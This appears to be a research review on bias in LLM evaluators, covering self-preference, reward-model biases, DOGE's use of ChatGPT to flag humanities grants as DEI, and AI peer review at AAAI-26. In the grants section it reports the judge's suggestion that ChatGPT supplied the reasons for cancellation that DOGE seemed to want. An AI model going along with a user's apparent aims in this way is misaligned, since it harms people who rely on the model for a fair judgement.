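*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured summaries with low perplexity more strongly than human experts did. GPT-4's ratings were also related to the perplexity of the source article, while the experts' ratings were not. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) extended this to models' preference for their own answers. Judges favoured low-perplexity answers whether or not they had written them, so models might prefer their own writing simply because it is predictable to them.

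The most careful recent measurement is in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). Judges from four model families, including Llama and Qwen, compared answers from all four, and no judge evaluated its own answers. To avoid mistaking quality for favouritism, the researchers tested whether a Qwen answer, for example, got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. On average, judges gave their own family's answers 6.7 percentage points more support. Those answers were also more predictable to the judges, with average log probabilities equivalent to a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers.

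Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability caused that share of the effect. Models in a family could share standards for what makes a good answer, which would make their answers both more predictable and more likely to be chosen by the judge. The translation results of Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation. Their judge's choices correlated with predictability and with similarity to English, but Zhang and colleagues say that tracing this to particular training data is hard.

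All of this evidence is correlational. An experiment would need pairs of texts that have the same content and that people judge equally good, but that differ in perplexity. The rewriting experiments with research papers come closest, but they changed tone, claims and vocabulary, and did not hold perplexity or any other aspect of predictability constant.

### Preferences from post-training

Training experiments show that both stages of training matter. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two small models, Llama and Gemma, using the same human preference data and settings. They then scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love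 and friendship.

Because everything else was the same, the starting model must have caused the difference. The original models already had these leanings before they were trained to follow instructions, so the leanings date from when the models learned to predict text. More preference data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but a reward model built from Qwen still differed from the other two after that much training. The experiment is the strongest evidence that early training can shape later scores, but it does not show whether the amount of text matters. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training data, and the experiment did not vary how much text on any subject that data contained.

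*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models similarly inherit a bias in writing style, slightly favouring text from the model they were built on, whichever preference data they had learned from. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) attached phrases referring to different social groups to identical answers. The starting models differed in which groups they preferred, but their preferences became alike after reward training on the same data, so the preference data, rather than the starting models, must have supplied most of the shared bias.

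Training on preference data could also unintentionally turn a slight human preference for a style into a strong preference in the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the answers people had preferred in a widely used dataset differed in style from those they had rejected. When judging controlled pairs, reward models trained on that dataset relied on these style differences more than people did.

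Post-training might also explain why the reward models ranked English last. If most of the preference data are in English, these models have had the most training in finding faults in English answers. The prompted LLMs ranked English near the bottom but not last, which is consistent with this explanation. Training one reward model on English comparisons and another on their Hindi translations would show whether reward models score answers most harshly in the language of their preference data.

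## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

The instructions that users write for an LLM evaluator can bias it, as can its training. One such instruction came before a US court. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums, libraries and other recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, got letters cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit President Trump had created that January, had selected many of the grants by asking ChatGPT whether each project related to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion).

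The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations and a group of authors sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents showing how grants were chosen for cancellation. She ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes the selection process in detail.

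### From spreadsheet to termination

Executive orders in January 2025 told federal agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff went through every award made since President Biden took office in January 2021 and rated its connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before.

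Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and labelled some of the results "Craziest Grants". He then used ChatGPT on the grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026) gives their number as 1,162. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination".

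For each grant, ChatGPT received a short description from the agency's spreadsheet and the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT did not receive the applications or the assessments by the experts who had recommended the projects.

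This format left little room for weighing evidence. The 120-character limit allowed about 20 words, and ChatGPT had to give its verdict first, so the explanation could justify the verdict but not influence it. Fox may have used a model that works through a question before writing its reply, but the opinion does not identify the version.

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He also marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged, at any level of risk. The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the list without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he called the grants marked not applicable "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and asked DOGE to keep funding projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent the termination letters under McDonald's name, most of them on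 2 April.

### How many grants ChatGPT flagged

ChatGPT flagged only some of the more than 1,400 grants that DOGE cancelled. McMahon's figure of 1,057 grants marked as DEI combines ChatGPT's "Yes" answers with the grants that NEH staff had flagged. About 400 more had no DEI flag from ChatGPT or the staff. Neither the opinion nor the plaintiffs' statement gives a separate count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers, but the other figures allow an estimate.

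| Group of grants | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT classified | 1,162 | Court documents |
| Neither staff nor ChatGPT flagged | about 400 | Court documents |
| ChatGPT flagged | about 760 | 1,162 − 400 |
| NEH staff flagged | about 300 | 1,057 − 760 |
| DOGE spared | about 40 | Court documents |

The estimate assumes that the 400 unflagged grants are the ones for which ChatGPT answered "No". The totals are consistent with this, since 1,057 plus 400, minus the 40 that DOGE spared, is a little over 1,400. If the estimate is right, ChatGPT flagged about two thirds of the grants it classified, and those grants make up just over half of the terminations.

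Many of those grants would probably have lost their funding even without ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so the 40 or so survivors presumably all came from the 400 without a flag. The other 360 or so lost their funding because DOGE treated grants from the Biden years as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. If ChatGPT had answered "No" every time and DOGE had spared the same tenth, only about 75 more grants would have survived.

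The grants that survived were mostly for archives, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The same reasoning might have spared a Boston Symphony Orchestra project to digitise old Boston Pops broadcasts, including the concert for the bicentennial of American independence. ChatGPT had flagged that project on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.

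### The reasons ChatGPT gave

"How the City Became Plastic" is a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials and affected waste management, and added "#DEI". Nothing in that explanation concerns diversity, equity or inclusion. The answer also broke Fox's rules by running to nearly 180 characters and using the phrase "this description", which the full prompt had forbidden, according to the list of exhibits that ACLS (2026) published.

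In other cases a single word seems to have been enough. A whaling museum wanted to build a pavilion around a full-size whale skeleton, and in its description it promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. ChatGPT answered that this was "aligned with DEI principles". Another project would have digitised flap books, old medical books with parts that readers can lift. ChatGPT flagged it for promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald testified was a mischaracterisation. Asking whether a project relates "at all" to DEI makes answers like these more likely.

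Fox agreed with some of ChatGPT's classifications. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the worst single case of anti-Black violence in the years after the American Civil War. ChatGPT flagged it because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox testified that this was correct because the film was "focused on a singular race". McDonald did not think the film involved DEI.

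McMahon also compares two grants about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, explaining that the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon treats the difference as a distinction by race. The two descriptions also differ in their activities and wording, so the comparison does not isolate ethnicity as a counterfactual swap would.

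The American Council of Learned Societies adds that ChatGPT never flagged a grant because it concerned a white, male or heterosexual group. A near exception is the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, which ChatGPT flagged for celebrating Dutch colonial architecture and culture.

Fox never asked ChatGPT to judge the projects' quality, which makes this case unlike the audits of paper and essay scores. "Yes" may even be the correct answer for the project on Chinese American veterans, given how broad the question was. The bias arose when DOGE used the answer as a reason to cancel the grant, since a project's connection with a minority group has no bearing on its quality.

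### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination in the selection came from ChatGPT. It said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the reasons into its lists word for word. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that, under the Constitution, AI classifications become a government's own when it adopts them in an official decision.

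She ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds. First, Congress had given authority over the grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. The government claimed that McDonald had made the final decisions, but he had written to Fox that "it's your decision".

Second, the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because DOGE cancelled grants for expressing views it associated with DEI or for being linked to the Biden administration. The government replied that it does not have to fund every kind of expression, and the Supreme Court has upheld limits on what federal money may support. McMahon answered that Congress had set the limits in those cases. Here, Congress had told the agency to support work on minority and tribal communities, and DOGE treated such work as a reason to withdraw support.

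Third, the terminations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to cancel grants. The government said it was rewarding merit and cutting waste, but McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects.

Only part of this ruling concerns AI. DOGE would have lacked authority even if its staff had read every application carefully. McMahon also did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the claim for which the quality of the ChatGPT review might have mattered most. The ruling therefore does not forbid agencies from screening grants with an LLM, but it holds them responsible for the classifications they adopt.

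McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. According to the Authors Guild, her order covers all affected grantees because the Guild's suit was a class action. The government appealed in 2026, so the legal conclusions may not be final. The council had separately appealed in August 2025 over an earlier order that dismissed some of the claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

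### Aim, wording and model

Although the court did not need to separate ChatGPT's part in the outcome from DOGE's, an institution that wants to use an LLM for similar work needs to, because the remedies differ. A better prompt would help if the wording caused the problem, and a better model would help if ChatGPT misclassified the projects. Neither would help much if the officials meant to cancel nearly everything.

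The officials' aim is the easiest of these to establish. Fox was looking for objectionable grants before he used ChatGPT, and he gave it only grants that NEH staff had cleared. Most of the grants that ChatGPT also cleared still lost their funding.

The effects of the wording and the model are much harder to separate, because Fox used only one question and one tool. The words "at all" and the missing definition very probably raised the number of flags, but nobody knows how many of the 760 or so would have remained if he had asked whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose. The plastics answer looks like the model's mistake, since a careful person would have answered "No" to the same question. However, McMahon picked striking examples from more than a thousand answers, so these cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

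McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want. But the question did not mention cancellation, and about a third of the answers were apparently "No". Her suggestion is more plausible if Fox put all the descriptions into one conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones, than if he started a new conversation for each grant.

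A proper test is feasible because the descriptions and answers survive in a spreadsheet. A researcher would need the same version of ChatGPT and would have it classify each description several times to measure random error. To measure the effect of the wording, the researcher would change one feature of the question at a time, for instance by deleting "at all", adding a definition or asking for the explanation before the verdict. Running the same questions on other models would show how much the results depended on ChatGPT.

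The test would also need experts to classify the descriptions using the same definition, without seeing any model's answers. Comparing their classifications with the models' would give an error rate. The test could also replace "Chinese American" with "West Texan" in the veterans' description, leaving the rest unchanged, to see whether the models' answers change. With four questions, three models and five repeats, the 1,162 descriptions would require about 70,000 short answers.

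### The same articles under partisan instructions

Thelwall found topic differences in life-science scores under neutral instructions. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall and two colleagues tested different instructions on the same set of sociology articles. A paradigm is a set of shared beliefs about what counts as knowledge and good research. Positivists, for instance, believe that science can measure social facts objectively, while interpretivists believe that no neutral standpoint exists.

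In the first of two studies, ChatGPT 5 named eight pairs of competing paradigms and wrote database searches to find articles from each. The searches supplied 1,490 articles published since 2024. GPT-4o mini then scored each title and abstract from 1 to 4 using the REF's guidelines, under five versions of the prompt:

- a neutral request for a score
- an instruction to follow the article's own paradigm
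- an instruction to follow the article's own paradigm and oppose its rival
- an instruction to follow the rival paradigm
- an instruction to follow the rival paradigm and oppose the article's own

The model scored every article 25 times, five under each version. Articles scored only slightly higher when the model was told to follow their own paradigm than under the neutral version. Telling it to follow the rival paradigm lowered scores, and the last version, which also opposed the article's paradigm, gave the lowest average for 14 of the 16 paradigms. The exceptions were Marxist sociology and materialist feminism, which traces gender inequality to economic structures. The instructions therefore lowered scores for opposing paradigms more than they raised scores for the model's assigned paradigm.

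When one of the researchers checked 200 of the articles ChatGPT found, only 66% matched the intended paradigm. Articles from the wrong paradigm blur the contrast between the prompts, so the overall effect may be larger than it appears. They also make the results for individual paradigms unreliable.

The second study fixed much of this with revised paradigms, better searches and 3,940 articles. In a new check of 200 articles, 87% matched. The researchers also made the prompts subtler. The new prompts told the model what it believed without naming a paradigm, and instructed it to "attach less value" to the rival belief rather than oppose it.

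The prompt that devalued an article's paradigm still gave the lowest average score for seven of the ten paradigms. For six of those, the averages from the neutral prompt and the prompt that took the paradigm's own view were both outside the margin of error. Scores fell most for interpretivist articles judged under positivist instructions. Marxist and materialist feminist articles again scored no worse under the rival view than under their own. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have learned that sociologists who study culture still accept arguments about economic conditions.

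Under the neutral prompt, most rival pairs got similar scores, so the experiment does not show that ChatGPT prefers any paradigm by default. It also covered only one field and one small model, and few institutions would tell a grader to devalue a whole school of thought. DOGE asked ChatGPT for a label, whereas the experiment used scores.

Instructions can also be partisan by accident. The REF's guidelines include rigour as a criterion. A positivist may take this to mean reproducible results, while an interpretivist may take it to include researchers' reflections on their own influence on the research. A funder that defined rigour only in the positivist sense might lower the scores of interpretivist work while believing it was neutral.

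DOGE's spreadsheet listed a reason for each flag, and those reasons became evidence in court. In the sociology experiment, however, the model's written comments would not have revealed the bias. The researchers found no report that attributed a low score to the article's failure to fit a paradigm. They could see the bias only by comparing the same article's scores under different instructions.

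## AI reviews in use, the comparison with human reviewers and the remedies tried

DOGE staff copied ChatGPT's verdicts into their lists, but the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference used an AI reviewer that gave comments without scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how it wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review. Each paper also received at least two human reviews, and the AI did not replace any human reviewer.

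### What the AAAI-26 system received and how people rated it

The system ran on GPT-5, the most capable model OpenAI offered at the time. It received each paper as both a PDF and text, because the model had misread equations and tables in PDFs during early tests. The papers were meant to be anonymous. The system examined each paper's main claim, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

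Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one AI or human review, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews were rated better than human ones on six of the nine questions that compared them. They led by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors, their largest lead, and by 0.48 for thoroughness. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Of those asked about the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not.

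The overall figures need some care because answering was voluntary and because the AI and human reviews were rated by different mixes of authors and committee members. Committee members filled in 71% of the questionnaires about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If authors judge any review of their own paper more harshly than committee members do, combining the two groups makes the AI reviews look better than they were. This cannot fully explain the preference for AI reviews, however, because it was stronger among authors alone than among committee members alone.

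As their one check for bias, the organisers had a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, screen every review for judgements that might be biased by gender, geography or other factors, and people read the reviews it flagged. This could catch an openly prejudiced remark, but not a review that lists six weaknesses where an equally good paper on another topic would get four. That kind of bias only shows when someone compares reviews, and o4-mini did not receive the paper either. Biswas and colleagues break down some survey results by the respondent's role and by whether the paper was accepted, but apparently not by topic, country or first language.

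Some respondents praised the AI reviews as more objective than human ones, though an author who has seen one review of one paper can't judge this well. Others complained that the system misjudged novelty and significance or had a shallow understanding of their research area. If it understands some areas less well than others, its reviews could be biased by topic, but the survey can't show whether they are.

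Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted error. The system caught 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% when GPT-5 wrote a review from a single prompt. The 120 original papers included 39 on game theory and economics but only two on humans and AI, too few to tell whether the system misses more errors in some fields than in others.

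### The case for AI reviewers

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they may write better reviews than humans do. King and Worthington tested this against unusually good human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. The service supplied 124 manuscripts and 134 expert reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

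The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than Claude. It compared each human review with the AI review of the same manuscript twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times. With the purpose-written prompt, the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and in the other two the winner changed with the order. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each without knowing which review was the AI's. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases (87%), according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). King and Worthington report that, across all judges and all aspects of a review, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs.

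Several earlier experiments suggest that a model might prefer another model's prose, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in an AI style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage, as they did when only reviews of similar length were compared. A check against the manuscripts also found that 5.5% of the assessed claims in the AI reviews were wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% in the human reviews (152 of 956).

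Critics object that the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how convincing a criticism sounded but not whether it was right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, that a model had drawn up the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the manuscripts included little qualitative research. The lack of qualitative research matters most for topic bias. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in nearly every pair, so it must have done so for most of whatever qualitative papers there were, but two models could share a blind spot about such work.

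Model judges can also favor reviews for qualities other than useful criticism. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a model gave much higher marks to reviews by a Qwen model than to human reviews, although the Qwen reviews covered only 26% of the concerns that human reviewers had treated as essential. The human reviewers may have been wrong about some of those concerns, but the omissions make it unclear whether the Qwen reviews were better.

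AI reviewers did less well when scientists judged them, though the models were older. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the worst on 73.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro matched or beat the best on about 30%. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct than the best human reviewer's, but more often significant and well supported.

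King and Worthington cite two comparisons at journals, which had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reports raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT's. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded from this comparison that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) had two editors score reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal on seven qualities, with the source of each review disguised. Reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini averaged 13.2 out of 14, and human reviews averaged 11.4.

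These results may not conflict. The first concerns how many points a review raises. The second includes qualities such as balance, focus and a clear recommendation, and a tidy review could score well on these while raising fewer points. The AI reviews in cardiology were also no better than the human reviewers at predicting the journal's decisions. They matched 27 of 40, while the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched 23 of 32. The human reviewers had an advantage in this comparison, because the journal presumably had their reports when it decided.

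In one study, the newest models also predicted how human reviewers would rank papers better than another human reviewer did. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured how well a single reviewer's ranking of ICLR 2027 submissions, whether model or human, agreed with the average of two other human reviewers. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for a single human. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had correlations of 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for a single human.

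### Why better reviews can still be biased

None of this evidence shows whether AI reviewers are fair. Suppose two equally good papers, one from a famous university and one from a little-known one, each have ten real faults. A human expert finds four in each, while an AI reviewer finds six in the famous university's paper and nine in the other. A judge prefers the AI review of each paper because it is more thorough than the human one. Every fault the AI lists is real, so its reviews also pass an accuracy check. But an editor who reads them will think the little-known university's paper is worse, which the human reviews would not suggest.

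King and Worthington could not have detected this with their design. The manuscripts were anonymous, so the model was given no author line for the matched reviews, and rapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft rather than to grade it. Their main results are broken down by aspect of a review, such as methods and framing, not by research field. With web search, the model ran about 12 searches per review and may have come across the authors' names, but neither this study nor the cardiology study varied author names.

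A high correlation with human reviewers, such as Claude Opus 5.5's, is good evidence that a model has learned what reviewers value, including anything they value unfairly. It therefore does not show that the model is unbiased.

### How biased are human reviewers?

A biased AI reviewer could still be better than the people it assists. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991), the oldest of the large randomised tests, randomly assigned submissions to the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who either knew the authors' names or did not. Reviewers who did not know the names were more critical, and fewer of the papers they reviewed were accepted. The effect did not differ significantly between male and female authors. Anonymity made little difference to authors at the top universities and the lowest-ranked ones, but authors at universities just below the top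 and those outside academia did worse under it.

A later experiment found a much stronger effect of fame. Its organisers invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's. The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in status, so typical effects are surely smaller. But seniority also helped in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, and reviewers of medical abstracts have favoured prestigious institutions.

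The evidence on gender is more mixed. In a 2021 study of 145 journals, Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues found no systematic disadvantage for women. Fox and Paine (2019) examined more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology and evolution in *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*. Papers with female first authors were as likely as others to go out for review, but got slightly worse scores and more rejections. Part of the difference arose because men and women held different authorship roles.

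*Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* refers to findings in economics that women's published articles are cited more often than men's, which suggests that journals hold women to a higher standard. These comparisons are all observational, and none can measure a manuscript's quality independently. Results can also differ between fields without any of them being wrong.

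These figures can't be compared directly with the audits of models, because the papers, the names and the questions were all different. Having the laureate as the visible author cut rejections by 25 percentage points relative to anonymity, while attaching the names of AI pioneers raised the share of papers that GPT-4o rated borderline or better by 4.4 points. That gap may not mean that human reviewers are more impressed by fame. No study appears to have had people and models judge the same papers under swapped names. The closest study had native speakers and models rate the same Japanese emails, but it varied the wording. Without such a test, it is unclear whether replacing a human reviewer with a model would reduce prestige bias or increase it.

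### Where three models disagree with people

Without such a test, researchers can still examine where the models' judgements differ from human ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, selected 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which the conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, a higher honour. They matched the three groups by topic and had three models each review every paper once. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

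| Conference decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. GPT and Claude gave ratings close to the human ones, except for the papers chosen for talks, which they rated lower. Gemini gave all three groups higher ratings.

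The rating scale may partly explain the failure on talks. Reviewers could choose only even numbers, so the score from one model review could be 6 or 8 but nothing in between, while the average of several human reviews could be 6.5. The conference had also used those human reviews to help choose the talks.

The study may also be smaller than it appears. Its published test statistics do not fit 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but they fit 100 and 50 almost exactly. If those were the sample sizes, GPT rated a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half.

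In their written criticisms, the models also complained more often than people about missing comparisons with existing methods, and less often about computing costs. This could lead to a topic bias against papers that open up new problems, since they may have few existing methods to compare with. However, the researchers had matched the groups by topic and did not compare topics, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

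### Hiding names

Removing the author line is the only remedy certain to work against the bias it targets, because the author's name cannot change the score if the model receives exactly the same text whoever wrote the paper. It also takes little effort, and many conferences already do it.

Anonymised papers can still reveal who wrote them. The checks at AAAI-26 found several that did so through acknowledgements or links, and a model may recognise a well-known paper without them. A model that searches the web can also find a preprint that names the authors. The AAAI-26 system had instructions to disregard preprints, which lowers this risk as long as the model follows them.

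Hiding names does not reduce topic bias, language bias or any preference for confident or model-written prose. For grants, it may also hide relevant information about an applicant's laboratory.

### Telling the model to be fair

Instructing models to avoid bias is even easier, but there is little sign that it works. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez adapted their prompt from the conference's guidance and included the instruction to "be mindful of potential biases". They gave it to all three models, so they had no results without the instruction for comparison.

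In the experiments described earlier, telling language-model evaluators to ignore a feature did not reliably remove their bias. Graders told to ignore grammar still penalised non-native phrasing in essays, and most judges told to disregard language still favoured English answers to English questions. A stricter prompt against rewarding presentation did not consistently help either.

The right test would be to run a prestige audit with and without a fairness instruction, but no such study seems to exist. The instruction could also overcorrect and give obscure universities an unearned advantage. Until there is evidence, an institution should assume that the instruction leaves any existing bias in place.

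### Adjusting scores by group

An institution could instead correct the scores afterwards. The simplest method moves every group to the same average:

adjusted score = original score − group's average + overall average

In the invented example at the start, the biased grader gave the famous university's papers 4 and 8 and the little-known university's papers 3 and 7. The group averages are 6 and 5, and the overall average is 5.5. The adjustment turns the scores into 3.5 and 7.5 for both universities, so equally good papers get equal scores.

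This works only because the papers were equally good. If the little-known university's papers had deserved their 3 and 7, the same calculation would have introduced a bias. The adjustment helped with translated answers because their content was the same in every language, but real submissions may not be equally good.

One way around this is to estimate the correction from swapped names or translations and apply it to real submissions. But a single correction per group misses any bias that varies within the group. For example, it would barely change the TOEFL scores of Japanese speakers, because the grader's errors on their best essays nearly cancelled out its errors on their weakest.

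### Combining several models

Models differ so much that using only one seems risky. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Four rated between 80% and 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two gave that rating to only 7% to 17%. The actual conference accepted 27.4% of its submissions. The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.15 to 0.66.

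A majority vote among models does not correct leniency that most of them share. Verma describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models, most of them now old, reviewed 137 conference papers. Four of the six accepted nearly all the papers, so a majority vote would have too. The conference itself accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

Averaging the models' scores is better, but the model whose scores are most spread out dominates the average. Converting each model's scores to ranks before averaging prevents this. *Research Analysis*, a web page about three AI reviewers, warns that the most generous model dominates, but generosity alone can't have that effect because it leaves the papers' order unchanged.

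How much averaging reduces bias depends on whether the models are biased in the same direction. GPT-OSS was relatively generous to virus research and Gemma to machine learning, so a combined score would cancel some of both biases. Averaging would not cancel the prestige bias, because all nine models in the first audit favoured the stronger institutions. On the rough estimates given there, the prestige penalty was 0.18 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 0.13 for QwQ and 0.03 for Ministral. Averaging the three would give a penalty of about 0.11, nearly four times that of Ministral alone.

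There is some evidence that models agree with one another more than human reviewers do. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. Some of this agreement may reflect the papers' real quality, but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.26 for GPT and 0.12 for Claude). This suggests that part of the agreement comes from preferences the models share, which averaging their scores would preserve.

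### Leaving the decision to people

Most proposals keep a person in charge. Turner would let AI do much of the work of improving papers but thinks an accountable person must decide what a journal publishes, since this is a judgement about what a field should read. An editor who knows the field can overrule an AI review that treats a careful survey as second-rate, and authors can appeal to that editor.

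AI can still influence peer review when people sign every review and make every decision, as they did at ICLR 2024. Some reviewers there used AI to help write their reviews, and *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared these with other reviews of the same papers. When an AI-assisted review and an ordinary one gave different scores, the assisted one was higher in 53.4% of cases. Having an assisted review also raised a paper's chance of acceptance.

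Leaving the score out of AI reviews, as AAAI-26 did, probably weakens their influence on human reviewers but doesn't end it. Among committee members who answered, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 55.6% disagreed. Even if the true share who changed their evaluation were half of 13.8%, the AI reviews could have affected more than a thousand papers. People may also underestimate how much a list of weaknesses has swayed them.

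Any biases the human reviewers have also remain, and they may combine with the model's. An editor who already doubts interview research will find an AI review more convincing if it calls that research unrigorous. The AAAI-26 pilot cannot show how often anything like this happened, because every paper in full review received an AI review and there was no comparison group without one.

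## What the audits share, where they differ and how to design one

Like the AAAI-26 pilot, each of the other seven cases leaves something untested. The table sets out what each design can and cannot establish.

| Case | Held fixed | Varied | Yardstick | Models | Size of effect | What the design cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Text of 252 papers | University, along with country and name | Same paper, other author | Nine, 2024 to early 2025 | Up to about 0.18 points out of 10 (estimated) | How much is due to country or name |
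| *Prestige over merit* | Text of ten papers | University and name, separately | Same paper, other author | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | Scores 0.6% to 1.0% lower | Whether weaker papers or other models give the same result |
| Thelwall | Publisher and prompt | Topic, and whatever goes with it | A second model | GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, 2025 | 0.48 points between top and bottom journals, on a scale from 1 to 4 | How much of the gap is quality |
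| Li, Gu and colleagues | Keywords | Human or model writer, and the results | Human judges, 15 pairs | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 0.28 points out of 10 | Whether style or invented results raised the scores |
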